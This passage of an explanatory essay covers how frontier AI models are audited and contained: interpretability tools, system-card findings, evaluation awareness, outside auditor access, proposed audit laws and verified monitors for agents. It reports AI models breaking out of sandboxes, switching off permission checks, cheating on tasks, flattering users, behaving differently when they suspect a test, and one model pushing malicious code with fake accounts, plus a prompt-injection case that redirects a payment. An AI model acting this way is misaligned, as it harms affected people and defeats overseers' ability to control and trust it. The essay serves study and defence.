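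The detectors' training data included harmful and harmless requests, some disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. It also included requests that looked harmful but were not, such as a question about how many words a dangerous instruction contained. The final test had 3,850 requests from other datasets, with jailbreaks and ways of making harmless requests look harmful that were not in the training data.

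An ordinary probe on the full activation had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and about 0.999 on new data. Detectors that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. Detectors that combined about 20 features could, but they still did clearly worse than the probe on the new data. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

The autoencoders did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. One of the best features for spotting harmless requests responded to question marks, which worked only because the harmless set alone contained questions. The researchers then removed such differences in formatting. Otherwise, the ordinary probe might also have relied on question marks and done worse on new data.

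*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reached similar conclusions across many datasets. Adding autoencoders to a set of simpler methods gave no consistent improvement, and simpler methods could also find flaws in the data. Smith and colleagues decided to give autoencoder research lower priority but keep using autoencoders for exploration. That fits the game in which auditors used autoencoders to get their first clue to a hidden objective.

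These results may mean that "harmful intent" is not a single concept inside the model, or that the autoencoders fail to find the model's concepts. Nobody can tell which explanation is right by studying a real model, because its true features are unknown.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 directions they had chosen, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four leading types of autoencoder on these activations. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, each type accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Yet three types recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. The directions they recovered were almost all among the most common. This is a serious weakness for an audit, because a dangerous behaviour may depend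 on a feature that is rarely active.

The researchers then compared normal autoencoders with crippled versions on real language models. Some versions had random feature directions that training could not change, or could change only slightly. In another, the patterns that activated each feature were random. If the usual tests measured whether an autoencoder had found real concepts, the crippled versions should have failed them.

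| Test | Normal | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| How well labels describe features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact by editing features | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Rebuilding the activation | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The third row is the most troubling, because intervention is supposed to be the strongest check on an explanation. The result is plausibly due to the number of features. In one of the models, an autoencoder had 73,728 directions for activations of 2,304 numbers, so even random directions may include some that produce the desired change. The other parts of the autoencoders with random directions still learned from data, so the experiment doesn't show that the features of normal autoencoders are meaningless. But a successful edit is weak evidence for a label unless random features do worse on the same test.

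### When one model describes another

Activation oracles have a similar problem with baselines. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) reports that its oracles matched or beat the best existing interpretability methods on auditing tests. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) warns that such scores can mislead because an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and then answer from that text. If someone asks why the lending chatbot is about to refuse, the oracle might recover the words "I have no job" and guess the reason, as anyone reading the conversation could.

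Oracles also invent details. In one test, they had to name a word that a model was keeping secret, and they were right 46.6% of the time. Bauer and colleagues then asked for ten answers in each case and accepted a word only if at least eight agreed. This gave an answer in 19.4% of cases, and 94.3% of those answers were correct. The filter would therefore reduce an auditor's wrong answers from 53.4% of all cases to about 1%, but also reduce the right ones from 46.6% to about 18%.

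Results also depend on how the oracle is scored. On a test for flattery, the original oracle was right only half the time because it tended to answer "no" to everything. Yet its probability of answering "yes" was higher when the model was flattering the user, and scoring it by that probability gave an AUROC of 0.83. Bauer and colleagues improved the oracles' training, but the oracles they trained for narrow tasks consistently failed to beat ordinary probes.

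Natural language autoencoders also produce false descriptions of a model's activations. One description included the false claim that a conversation contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". People can catch such errors by reading the conversation, but they have no comparable record for checking claims about a model's reasoning. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many descriptions and tries to confirm them by independent methods. The tool also generates hundreds of tokens for each activation, so applying it to every token of a long conversation takes too much computation.

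### Predicting behaviour from an explanation

An explanation is most useful to an overseer if it helps her predict what the system will do next. Researchers call this property simulatability. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two ways to test it. In forward simulation, someone sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, someone sees a decision with its explanation and predicts what would happen if the input changed.

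Suppose a neural network refuses an applicant a loan, and the explanation is that repayments would exceed 40% of income. If the network still refuses when repayments fall to 35% and nothing else changes, the explanation was wrong or incomplete.

The test needs a baseline, because people can often predict decisions without any explanation. If an officer is right 80% of the time without explanations and 85% with them, the explanations removed only a quarter of the errors. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) makes this comparison in seven subject areas, using frontier models' explanations of their own answers. The explanations helped with prediction, and models had some advantage in explaining themselves. However, these are black-box explanations, and a deceptive model could write misleading ones.

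To test explanations based on a model's internals, researchers often have another language model predict the first model's outputs. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) shows that this predictor can succeed without using the explanation. If the task is to predict how a classifier will label film reviews, a capable language model can just read the review. Earlier researchers anonymised the task to try to make the predictor rely on the explanation. Without such a control, a high score may reflect the predictor's own ability more than the quality of the explanation.

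### A brain scan or one layer of defence

Amodei hopes for an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of finding many kinds of problem, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. In 2025 he set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027, and bet strongly that the full scan would exist within five to ten years. His main argument is that behaviour is poor evidence of honesty, because a deceptive model can lie when asked whether it is deceptive.

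Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, once held a similar view but argued against it in 2025. Nanda agrees that a model can fake its behaviour but thinks that inspecting its internals has equally deep problems. Interpretability tools miss things, their explanations can't be checked against a known true one, and a capable model might learn to hide its reasoning from them. Nanda therefore doubts that any current approach, internal or external, can give high confidence about systems far more capable than people.

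Nanda still sees interpretability as a valuable layer of defence. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he described himself as a convert to probes, which he called "really boring" but effective. They need so little compute that they can run on every answer and trigger a more compute-intensive check when they detect something suspicious. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains that his team has given up trying to fully reverse-engineer models and now prefers work that it can test on practical tasks.

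An extra layer helps most when its mistakes differ from those of the existing layers. If questioning misses 30% of deceptive models and a probe misses 60%, and these failures are independent, the two together miss 18%. If the probe catches only models that questioning would have caught, the two together still miss 30%.

I find Nanda's position better supported at present. Amodei's scan would have to detect deception that arose in training, and lie detectors did worst on trained lies. Cooney and colleagues consider it plausible that detectors could assist a wider audit, but far out of reach that they could justify 95% confidence about what a model believes. *AuditBench* also supports Nanda's position, since white-box tools had no overall advantage in it. None of this refutes Amodei's longer-term bet, and natural language autoencoders are a real advance since he made it.

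Dalrymple and colleagues regard interpretability as weaker assurance than proof, and their scale of verifiers ranks searches that use a model's internal activity below the levels that give strong guarantees. The experiments support this ranking, since none of these tools gives a sound limit on how often a model will misbehave. But no one can prove that a large chatbot is honest, so the alternatives to interpretability are other kinds of imperfect evidence. Researchers can also combine interpretability with proof, as in the compact proofs for small transformers.

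In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field to ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They find it unclear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests handle badly. The risks they list include false confidence from a partial or mistaken understanding of a model.

### Why finding nothing proves little

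That risk is greatest when an inspection finds nothing. A probe tests only for the property its makers chose. An autoencoder may lack the relevant feature, especially if the feature is rare. A traced circuit explains only one answer. Activations also show only what a network does with the inputs it receives, so a harmful mechanism that needs a trigger may not affect any activation until the trigger appears.

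A clean result from an interpretability tool is more reassuring if the tool misses fewer harmful mechanisms. Suppose 10% of models of some kind contain a harmful mechanism, and an inspection finds it in 40% of those models and never raises a false alarm. Among 1,000 models, 100 have the mechanism, and the inspection misses it in 60 of them. It also clears the 900 harmless models, so 60 of the 960 cleared models have the mechanism. A clean result therefore lowers the probability that a model has the mechanism only from 10% to about 6%. With a detection rate of 98%, it would lower the probability to about 0.2%.

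Auditors can estimate the detection rate only from models whose flaws they already know about, and the lie detector results show that such estimates can transfer badly to other models. When a tool does report a flaw, auditors can confirm it more easily. For example, an inspector who suspects that the lending network penalises women can submit pairs of applications that differ only in sex and count the refusals for each sex.

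## What audits of frontier models have found

Before releasing a new model, the leading AI developers audit it and publish the results in a document called a system card, which can be more than 200 pages long. Their auditors use many of the techniques from the experiments with planted behaviours, but nobody can tell them afterwards what they missed. A bank that wants to build a lending chatbot on such a model depends heavily on these audits.

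### The audit of Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one audit in detail. The two names refer to the same weights with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which blocks some requests about biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 blocks fewer and is available only to vetted people and organisations.

Anthropic's staff ran most of the tests. To find out whether the model behaved as people intended, they took these steps:

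1. They monitored the model while employees used it inside the company.
2. They reviewed its training for cheating, lying and remarks about how a grader would score its answers.
3. They ran an automated behavioural audit, of the kind Anthropic also tried on its saboteur models.
4. They inspected the model's internal activity to judge how far they could trust the other results.
5. They measured how well the model could evade safeguards, for example by completing a hidden task unnoticed or by misbehaving only very rarely.
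6. They collected results from outside testers.

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was one of the outside testers. For 10 business days, it could prompt the model and read its answers and reasoning. Anthropic also gave METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview one employee. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic and ran only a few tests of its own. It examined how well the model could do AI research, which is separate from whether the model is honest.

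In the automated audit, Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5. It accepted users' unverifiable claims of authorisation more readily than Opus 5 did, but was less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it had finished a task. The company's internal monitoring caught it working around safety checks and, very occasionally, starting other agents with their permission checks switched off. These cases made up fewer than 100 in every million monitored replies. During outside testing, the model exploited a flaw in its sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, to read files outside it.

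Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no overtly malicious actions and no long-running deception. But the model was among the best Anthropic had tested at controlling what its written reasoning contains and at completing hidden tasks without detection. Anthropic calls these results weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, which makes the lack of detected deception less reassuring.

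Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. The company judged that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It therefore gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. It also rated as low the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model pursues something other than what people intend.

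Such decisions depend heavily on judgement. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the next system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and agrees with most of Anthropic's conclusions, but wants to know what results would have changed them. In one exercise, teams used Mythos 5.2 on difficult research problems, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. An overseer can see that the time estimate is rising, but can't tell how high it would have to go before Anthropic decided differently.

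### How often models break the rules

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in a deliberately weakened sandbox to see whether the model would exploit the weaknesses. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The figure was 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, released five months before Mythos 5.2.

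OpenAI reports an even larger improvement. After an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards did so in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

A developer that builds a test around a known failure may fix that failure and leave similar ones in place. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested GPT-6 Astra and found that the model still went beyond the limits of its task in a minority of cases, even when those limits were explicit, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. Some of these cases were simulated supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people's programs rely on.

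Outside tests also let buyers compare models from different developers. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which shows how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

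Google makes both Gemini models, yet one cheated almost eight times as often as the other. A bank therefore can't judge a model by its developer's reputation. It also can't assume the same rates would apply to loan applications, which may give a model more or fewer opportunities to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios do.

Cheating makes tests of ability less reliable too, because a model that exploits a flaw in the test may seem able to do a task it can't do. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

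### Failures that the audits missed

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it too agreeable. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had done well in automated evaluations and that the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive figures. Its release process did not include a test for sycophancy.

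OpenAI had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The trial with users was a poor safeguard against this fault, because people who enjoy flattery will rate a flattering model highly. OpenAI said it would let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics were good.

A more recent case involved actions against real people. When Anthropic (2026) released Mythos 5 in June, it rated the model's alignment risk as "very low". On 25 June it corrected the system card's summary, which had mistakenly given the rating as "low".

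In July, AISI discovered that Mythos 5 had gone far beyond its task in a cybersecurity exercise. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and the cyber safeguards used on Anthropic's general-release models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). The attack caused no real-world harm.

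In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after this and other incidents in cybersecurity tests. The June audit had apparently made the company too confident.

Anthropic also missed an incident when it searched its own records. In July, it scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude models might have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January. Staff noticed the omission while assembling transcripts to share with METR, so preparing for outside review helped uncover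 the error.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. This search found the four known cases again and no others of similar severity.

Finding all four is only modest evidence that the search was thorough. A search with a 47% chance of catching each such case would still find all four about 5% of the time. Claude was also reviewing the conduct of other Claude models, and related models may have the same blind spots.

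### How auditors measure evaluation awareness

An audit can also miss a fault if the model recognizes that it is, or may be, being tested. This is called evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes two ways it can distort results. A model may deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, or it may appear more honest and cooperative than it would be in actual use.

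The easiest way to measure evaluation awareness is to read the model's reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. However, a model can consider the possibility and then dismiss it, or behave the same way regardless.

Counts of such remarks can mislead because they depend partly on how a model expresses itself. Anthropic found about 30% more of them in Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, than in its predecessor. It attributed the increase mainly to the model refusing more often and wording its refusals differently.

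A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. Internal activity indicated that Mythos Preview did this in roughly 29% of the main behavioural tests. Reading a model's reasoning may become less useful over time. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Futurum Group notes that Astra's reasoning is shorter and more compressed.

For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also used white-box inspection. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from the automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus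 5.

Anthropic's 43% and AISI's 96% measure different things. A model that considers whether it is being tested but doesn't change its behaviour would count towards AISI's figure but not Anthropic's. Anthropic's figure also depends on interpretability tools that can misread a model. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

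In the post, cheema also objects that Anthropic barely estimates how this awareness changes behaviour. An overseer learns little from knowing that it affected 43% of transcripts without also knowing whether it made the model behave better or worse.

### What a clean result means when the model suspects a test

Suppose auditors run 3,000 tests and find no misbehaviour. The rule of three would normally put the upper bound on the misbehaviour rate at 3/3,000, or 0.1%. But suppose the model suspects it is being tested in 96% of them, always behaves well when it does, and never suspects a test in real use. Then only 120 tests are informative, and the upper bound rises to 3/120, or 2.5%. If the model suspects a test in 43% of cases, 1,710 tests are informative and the bound is about 0.18%.

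This calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because a model may behave equally well whether or not it suspects a test. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, calls for this kind of consistency. The calculation is optimistic in another, because it treats the tests that the model did not recognise as typical of real use, when they may be the most mundane ones and offer little temptation to misbehave.

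Auditors can suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes how researchers identified patterns of internal activity linked to this recognition, weakened them, and ran tests again. Some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Mythos Preview's alignment results also became somewhat worse in a similar experiment. These results suggest that some of the models' good behaviour in ordinary tests depended on recognising the test.

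Such experiments give an overseer better evidence than counting suspicious remarks, because they measure a change in behaviour. But they can't show how a completely unsuspecting model would act, because the tools may miss some of the recognition, and weakening a pattern may disturb other parts of the model's reasoning.

Auditors can also make tests more realistic. AISI's tool, built on top of the automated auditor Petri, simulates the environments in which companies use models. OpenAI's method of replaying real users' conversations should also give a model fewer cues that it is being tested.

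A model may also behave worse because it believes its situation is not real. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI researchers recreated the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

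Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. This is sound advice, because a model in real use could justify bad behaviour in the same way. For example, a bank's agent could empty a customer's account after reasoning that the customer is fictional.

Newer models attacked less, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or evaluation awareness explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The same doubt applies to the fall from 39% to 3.1% in the weakened sandbox. It also applies to GPT-6.2 Astra's low cheating rate, because the OpenAI system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the model showed more signs of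 recognising evaluations. Improvements this large may well be mostly real, but the test scores alone can't establish that.

### What outside auditors can see

Auditors with little access have few ways to check for such effects. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of access besides black-box and white-box. Grey-box access gives auditors some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to different words. Outside-the-box access gives them information about how the developer built and tested the model, such as training data, source code, documentation and internal test results.

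Casper and colleagues argue that black-box audits depend too much on which inputs the auditors think of. A developer who knows the tests can also fix the tested answers without fixing the underlying fault. With white-box access, auditors can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, which makes the search for failures much more efficient. They can also retrain the model briefly to reveal a harmful ability it normally doesn't show.

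The experiments with planted behaviours support only part of this case. Access to training data helped auditors greatly in the game with the hidden objective, but white-box tools had no overall advantage in *AuditBench*. Those tools did not include some of the techniques Casper and colleagues describe, such as attacks that use the model's weights.

Developers worry that outsiders with white-box access could leak a valuable model. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could run any analysis they liked on the developer's computers without being able to copy the weights. Auditors could also work in secure rooms and accept a legal duty of confidentiality, as auditors in other industries do.

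*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and examines when auditors need more. It argues that black-box tests work on any kind of AI system and show how that system behaves in practice. They show less about behaviour in practice when a model can recognise a test.

In 2026, outside auditors of frontier models often had little more than black-box access. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 in June through an interface, with a small amount of information from Anthropic. It ran 38 of its hardest software tasks, but they were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. In September, METR (2026) had 10 business days with Opus 5.5 and stated that its report did not assess the model's alignment.

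METR got much more internal information for its 5 November report on how far AI had accelerated research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that research was moving at about 1.9 times the normal pace, and potentially up to 3 times. In September, Anthropic had reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 that its own measures showed no sustained doubling due to AI. Anthropic later decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, and Mowshowitz disagrees. Deeper access at least let METR produce an outside estimate that others can compare with the company's own.

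Auditors also need to be free to publish what they find. METR's tests of Anthropic's recent models were unpaid, but Anthropic could review and edit the summaries before METR approved the final text. Anthropic could veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Such a veto still weakens public confidence, because readers can't know whether a company has blocked other reviews.

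Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. They expect the terms of future reviews to differ, since Anthropic has announced new arrangements that would give independent evaluators more access to information.

### Whether people use the model that auditors tested

An audit applies to a particular version of a model. METR's (2026) observations on Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September, 47 days before the release, and concern an early snapshot. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Further training between the snapshot and the release could have changed the model's abilities or behaviour.

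The safeguards may differ as well. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that Fable and Mythos are still the same underlying model. A test of Mythos therefore shows what the weights can do, but not how often Fable's safeguards will block a customer's harmless question. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, its safeguards sent some users' requests to a weaker model that the audit of Fable's weights did not cover.

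Developers can also change a model after release without changing its name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A bank should therefore ask which version the auditors tested, insist on advance notice of updates, and repeat its own tests after each one. Cryptographic authentication of the kind Ammann proposes for proofs could also link an audit report to the exact weights a developer is running.

### Proposed audit laws

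Several proposals would give outsiders a right to more access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls for mandatory risk assessments, testing by outsiders, and evaluators inside AI companies. He also wants the government to be able to block risky training.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals from members of the US Congress. None was law as of 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

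Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which safety advocates consider weaker than the main bill then before Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That standard would be hard to meet with the evidence audits usually produce, such as a 3.1% rate of rule-breaking in a weakened sandbox.

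In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), Britain's AISI says it wants to help the industry develop technical standards, not impose requirements on developers. It also warns that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing their models.

An audit just before release comes too late to prevent harm from a model that employees have been using for weeks, which is a strong argument for placing evaluators inside companies. OpenAI now requires GPT-6 Astra and similar models to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them. Internal evaluators could check what that evaluation measures and whether managers respect the result when it would delay their work.

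## Verified checks around an opaque model

No audit can yet show that a frontier model will always behave as people intend. Engineers can instead put verified checks around the model or its results, without having to understand the model.

### A dose limit that holds whatever the controller does

Suppose a hospital uses a learned controller to decide how much painkiller a pump gives a patient. Nobody can prove that the controller's choices are sensible, so the hospital puts a runtime monitor between the controller and the pump. The monitor allows at most 2 mg in any ten minutes and at most 8 mg in any hour. (These figures are invented and don't describe a real drug.)

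The monitor keeps a list of past doses. When the controller requests a dose d, the monitor passes the request on only if

- doses in the past ten minutes + d ≤ 2 mg, and
- doses in the past hour + d ≤ 8 mg.

A dose stops counting towards the ten-minute limit exactly ten minutes after the pump gives it, and towards the one-hour limit exactly one hour after. Suppose the controller requests 2 mg every ten minutes from 10:00.

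| Time | Already given in the past hour | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 0 mg | Allow |
| 10:10 | 2 mg | Allow |
| 10:20 | 4 mg | Allow |
| 10:30 | 6 mg | Allow |
| 10:40 | 8 mg | Refuse |
| 10:50 | 8 mg | Refuse |
| 11:00 | 6 mg | Allow |

The proof of the hourly cap is short. When the monitor allows the last dose in any one-hour period, every earlier dose in that period is less than an hour old, so the monitor counts it. The total, including the last dose, is therefore at most 8 mg. The proof doesn't depend on how the controller works, so the cap still holds if the hospital retrains the controller or an attacker takes it over.

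The argument assumes that no dose is negative. If the monitor accepted a request for −5 mg, it would subtract 5 mg from its total and then allow too much. Writing out the full proof would reveal this mistake.

A proof would not reveal a badly chosen specification. Suppose the hospital had asked for at most 8 mg per clock hour, with the count returning to zero at 11:00. The monitor could then allow 2 mg at 10:20, 10:30, 10:40, 10:50, 11:00 and 11:10, which is 12 mg in less than an hour.

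Even the correct cap does not prevent doses that are too small, since a controller that gave no painkiller would always satisfy it. The cap may also be too high for a frail patient or someone who has already taken another sedative.

The hospital must also trust the clock, the list and the pump. If the pump fails to confirm a dose, the monitor should count the dose anyway, because the patient may have received it. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) applies the same principle to a permission system for AI agents, where a failed attempt still uses up the permission. Counting an unconfirmed dose protects against an overdose but may leave the patient in pain until a nurse checks the pump.

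### Systems that cannot simply stop

Refusing a dose is safe only if the patient can manage without it for a while. A moving car can't go without a command, so its monitor needs a safe one to substitute when it rejects the learned controller's choice.

The usual design is called the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. According to *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor can return control to the high-performance controller once the system is safe and stable. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the safe controller only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again, which is much easier to verify than good driving.

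In one version, the monitor approves an action only if the safe controller could still keep the system safe afterwards. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle 60 metres away, and full braking would stop it in 25 metres. The learned controller proposes to keep the same speed for another second. That would leave 40 metres, so the monitor allows it. Another second at that speed would leave only 20 metres, so the monitor rejects it and the safe controller brakes, stopping the car 15 metres from the obstacle.

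Each approval guarantees that braking will still work at the next step. So if braking works at the start, it always works, provided the monitor has the correct distance and the brakes perform as assumed. The monitor also brakes if it can't finish its calculation in time.

### Permission rules for AI agents

An AI agent acts through tools, for example by sending emails or making payments. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in text that the agent reads, and the agent may follow them. But the model only produces text, and other software has to carry out the actions it specifies. Engineers can put a monitor between the model and that software.

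*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents such a monitor, written in Lean, a programming language in which people can also write proofs that a computer checks. One rule allows an agent to exchange a customer's order only if the customer has confirmed that exact exchange. The agent's claim that the customer agreed doesn't count. The researchers proved that the monitor applies its rules correctly to every possible history of events. The monitor also refuses any action for which it lacks the necessary data.

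Tests of the monitor used five open-weight models. On a set of customer-service tasks, agents without the monitor carried out at least 33 forbidden actions, and agents with it carried out none. When the monitor reported which rule an agent had broken, the share of tasks completed fell from 72.7% to 70.9%, a difference that may be due to chance. When it reported only that it had refused the action, the share fell to 68.9%.

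Agents lost much more useful work on a second benchmark, which includes deliberate attacks. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of legitimate tasks completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Agents completed fewer tasks mainly because the researchers had given them permission to read information but not to change it. In telecoms, where legitimate tasks rarely required changes, agents still completed about 75% of them, while successful attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

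Other systems limit agents in different ways. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that tracks which information may have influenced each action. It can block an email to an outsider if the email depends on both an untrusted document and a secret file, yet allow one that depends on only one of them. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) describes a system that runs each agent and tool in a separate compartment on the seL4 kernel, which refuses any call to a tool the agent has no permission to use. *aiAuthZ* (2026) uses a strict list of permitted actions.

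| Study | Successful attacks, before and after | Legitimate tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sankar and colleagues | 57.9% → 5.9% | 53.1% → 12.5% |
| Alhindi | 48% → 7% | 68% → 58% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% |
| *aiAuthZ* | 0% → 0% | 100% → 80% |

The studies used different models and tasks, so the table doesn't show which system is best. Alhindi's experiment involved only 37 tasks, so the loss may be due to chance. The loss may also be unrealistically small, because Alhindi gave each agent exactly the tools that the benchmark's own solution used. The prototype ran in a configuration that seL4's proofs do not cover.

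The last row suggests that some newer models need less protection from known attacks. Two current models resisted all 20 attacks without help, and the strict list only made them less useful, because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. But 20 failed attacks are compatible with a success rate of up to about 14%, and a new attack may work better.

An agent can misuse a tool that it has permission to use. Every successful attack on Alhindi's restricted agents used only tools that the task required. About half made the agent pay the attacker with the payment tool it needed for paying a bill. A stricter rule could limit who may receive money, but rules about tools can't stop an agent from giving a harmful answer. In customer-service and travel tasks where the harm was in the answer itself, attacks succeeded in 30.2% of cases with Sankar and colleagues' monitor and 41.0% without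 it.

The guarantees also hold only if every important action passes through the monitor and the monitor has correct information. Alhindi recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment through a flaw in the software that controlled its only exit.

### Risks that arise between agents

Several agents can be dangerous together even if none has too much power alone. Alhindi built a team of agents that pays a company's suppliers. One agent could read suppliers' emails but had no access to the bank. The coordinator could change suppliers' bank details but could not read the emails.

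Before running the team of agents, Alhindi used a program to trace where text could travel and found that text from emails could reach the coordinator. Alhindi then sent the team an email containing a genuine invoice and a note telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's account. Other agents passed the note along, and the coordinator changed the account in 7 of 40 runs.

Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a simple program that extracts only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 runs, the note never reached an agent. This works because the team needs only a few facts from each email. It would not work for an agent that has to summarise a customer's complaint.

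### Changing the rules safely

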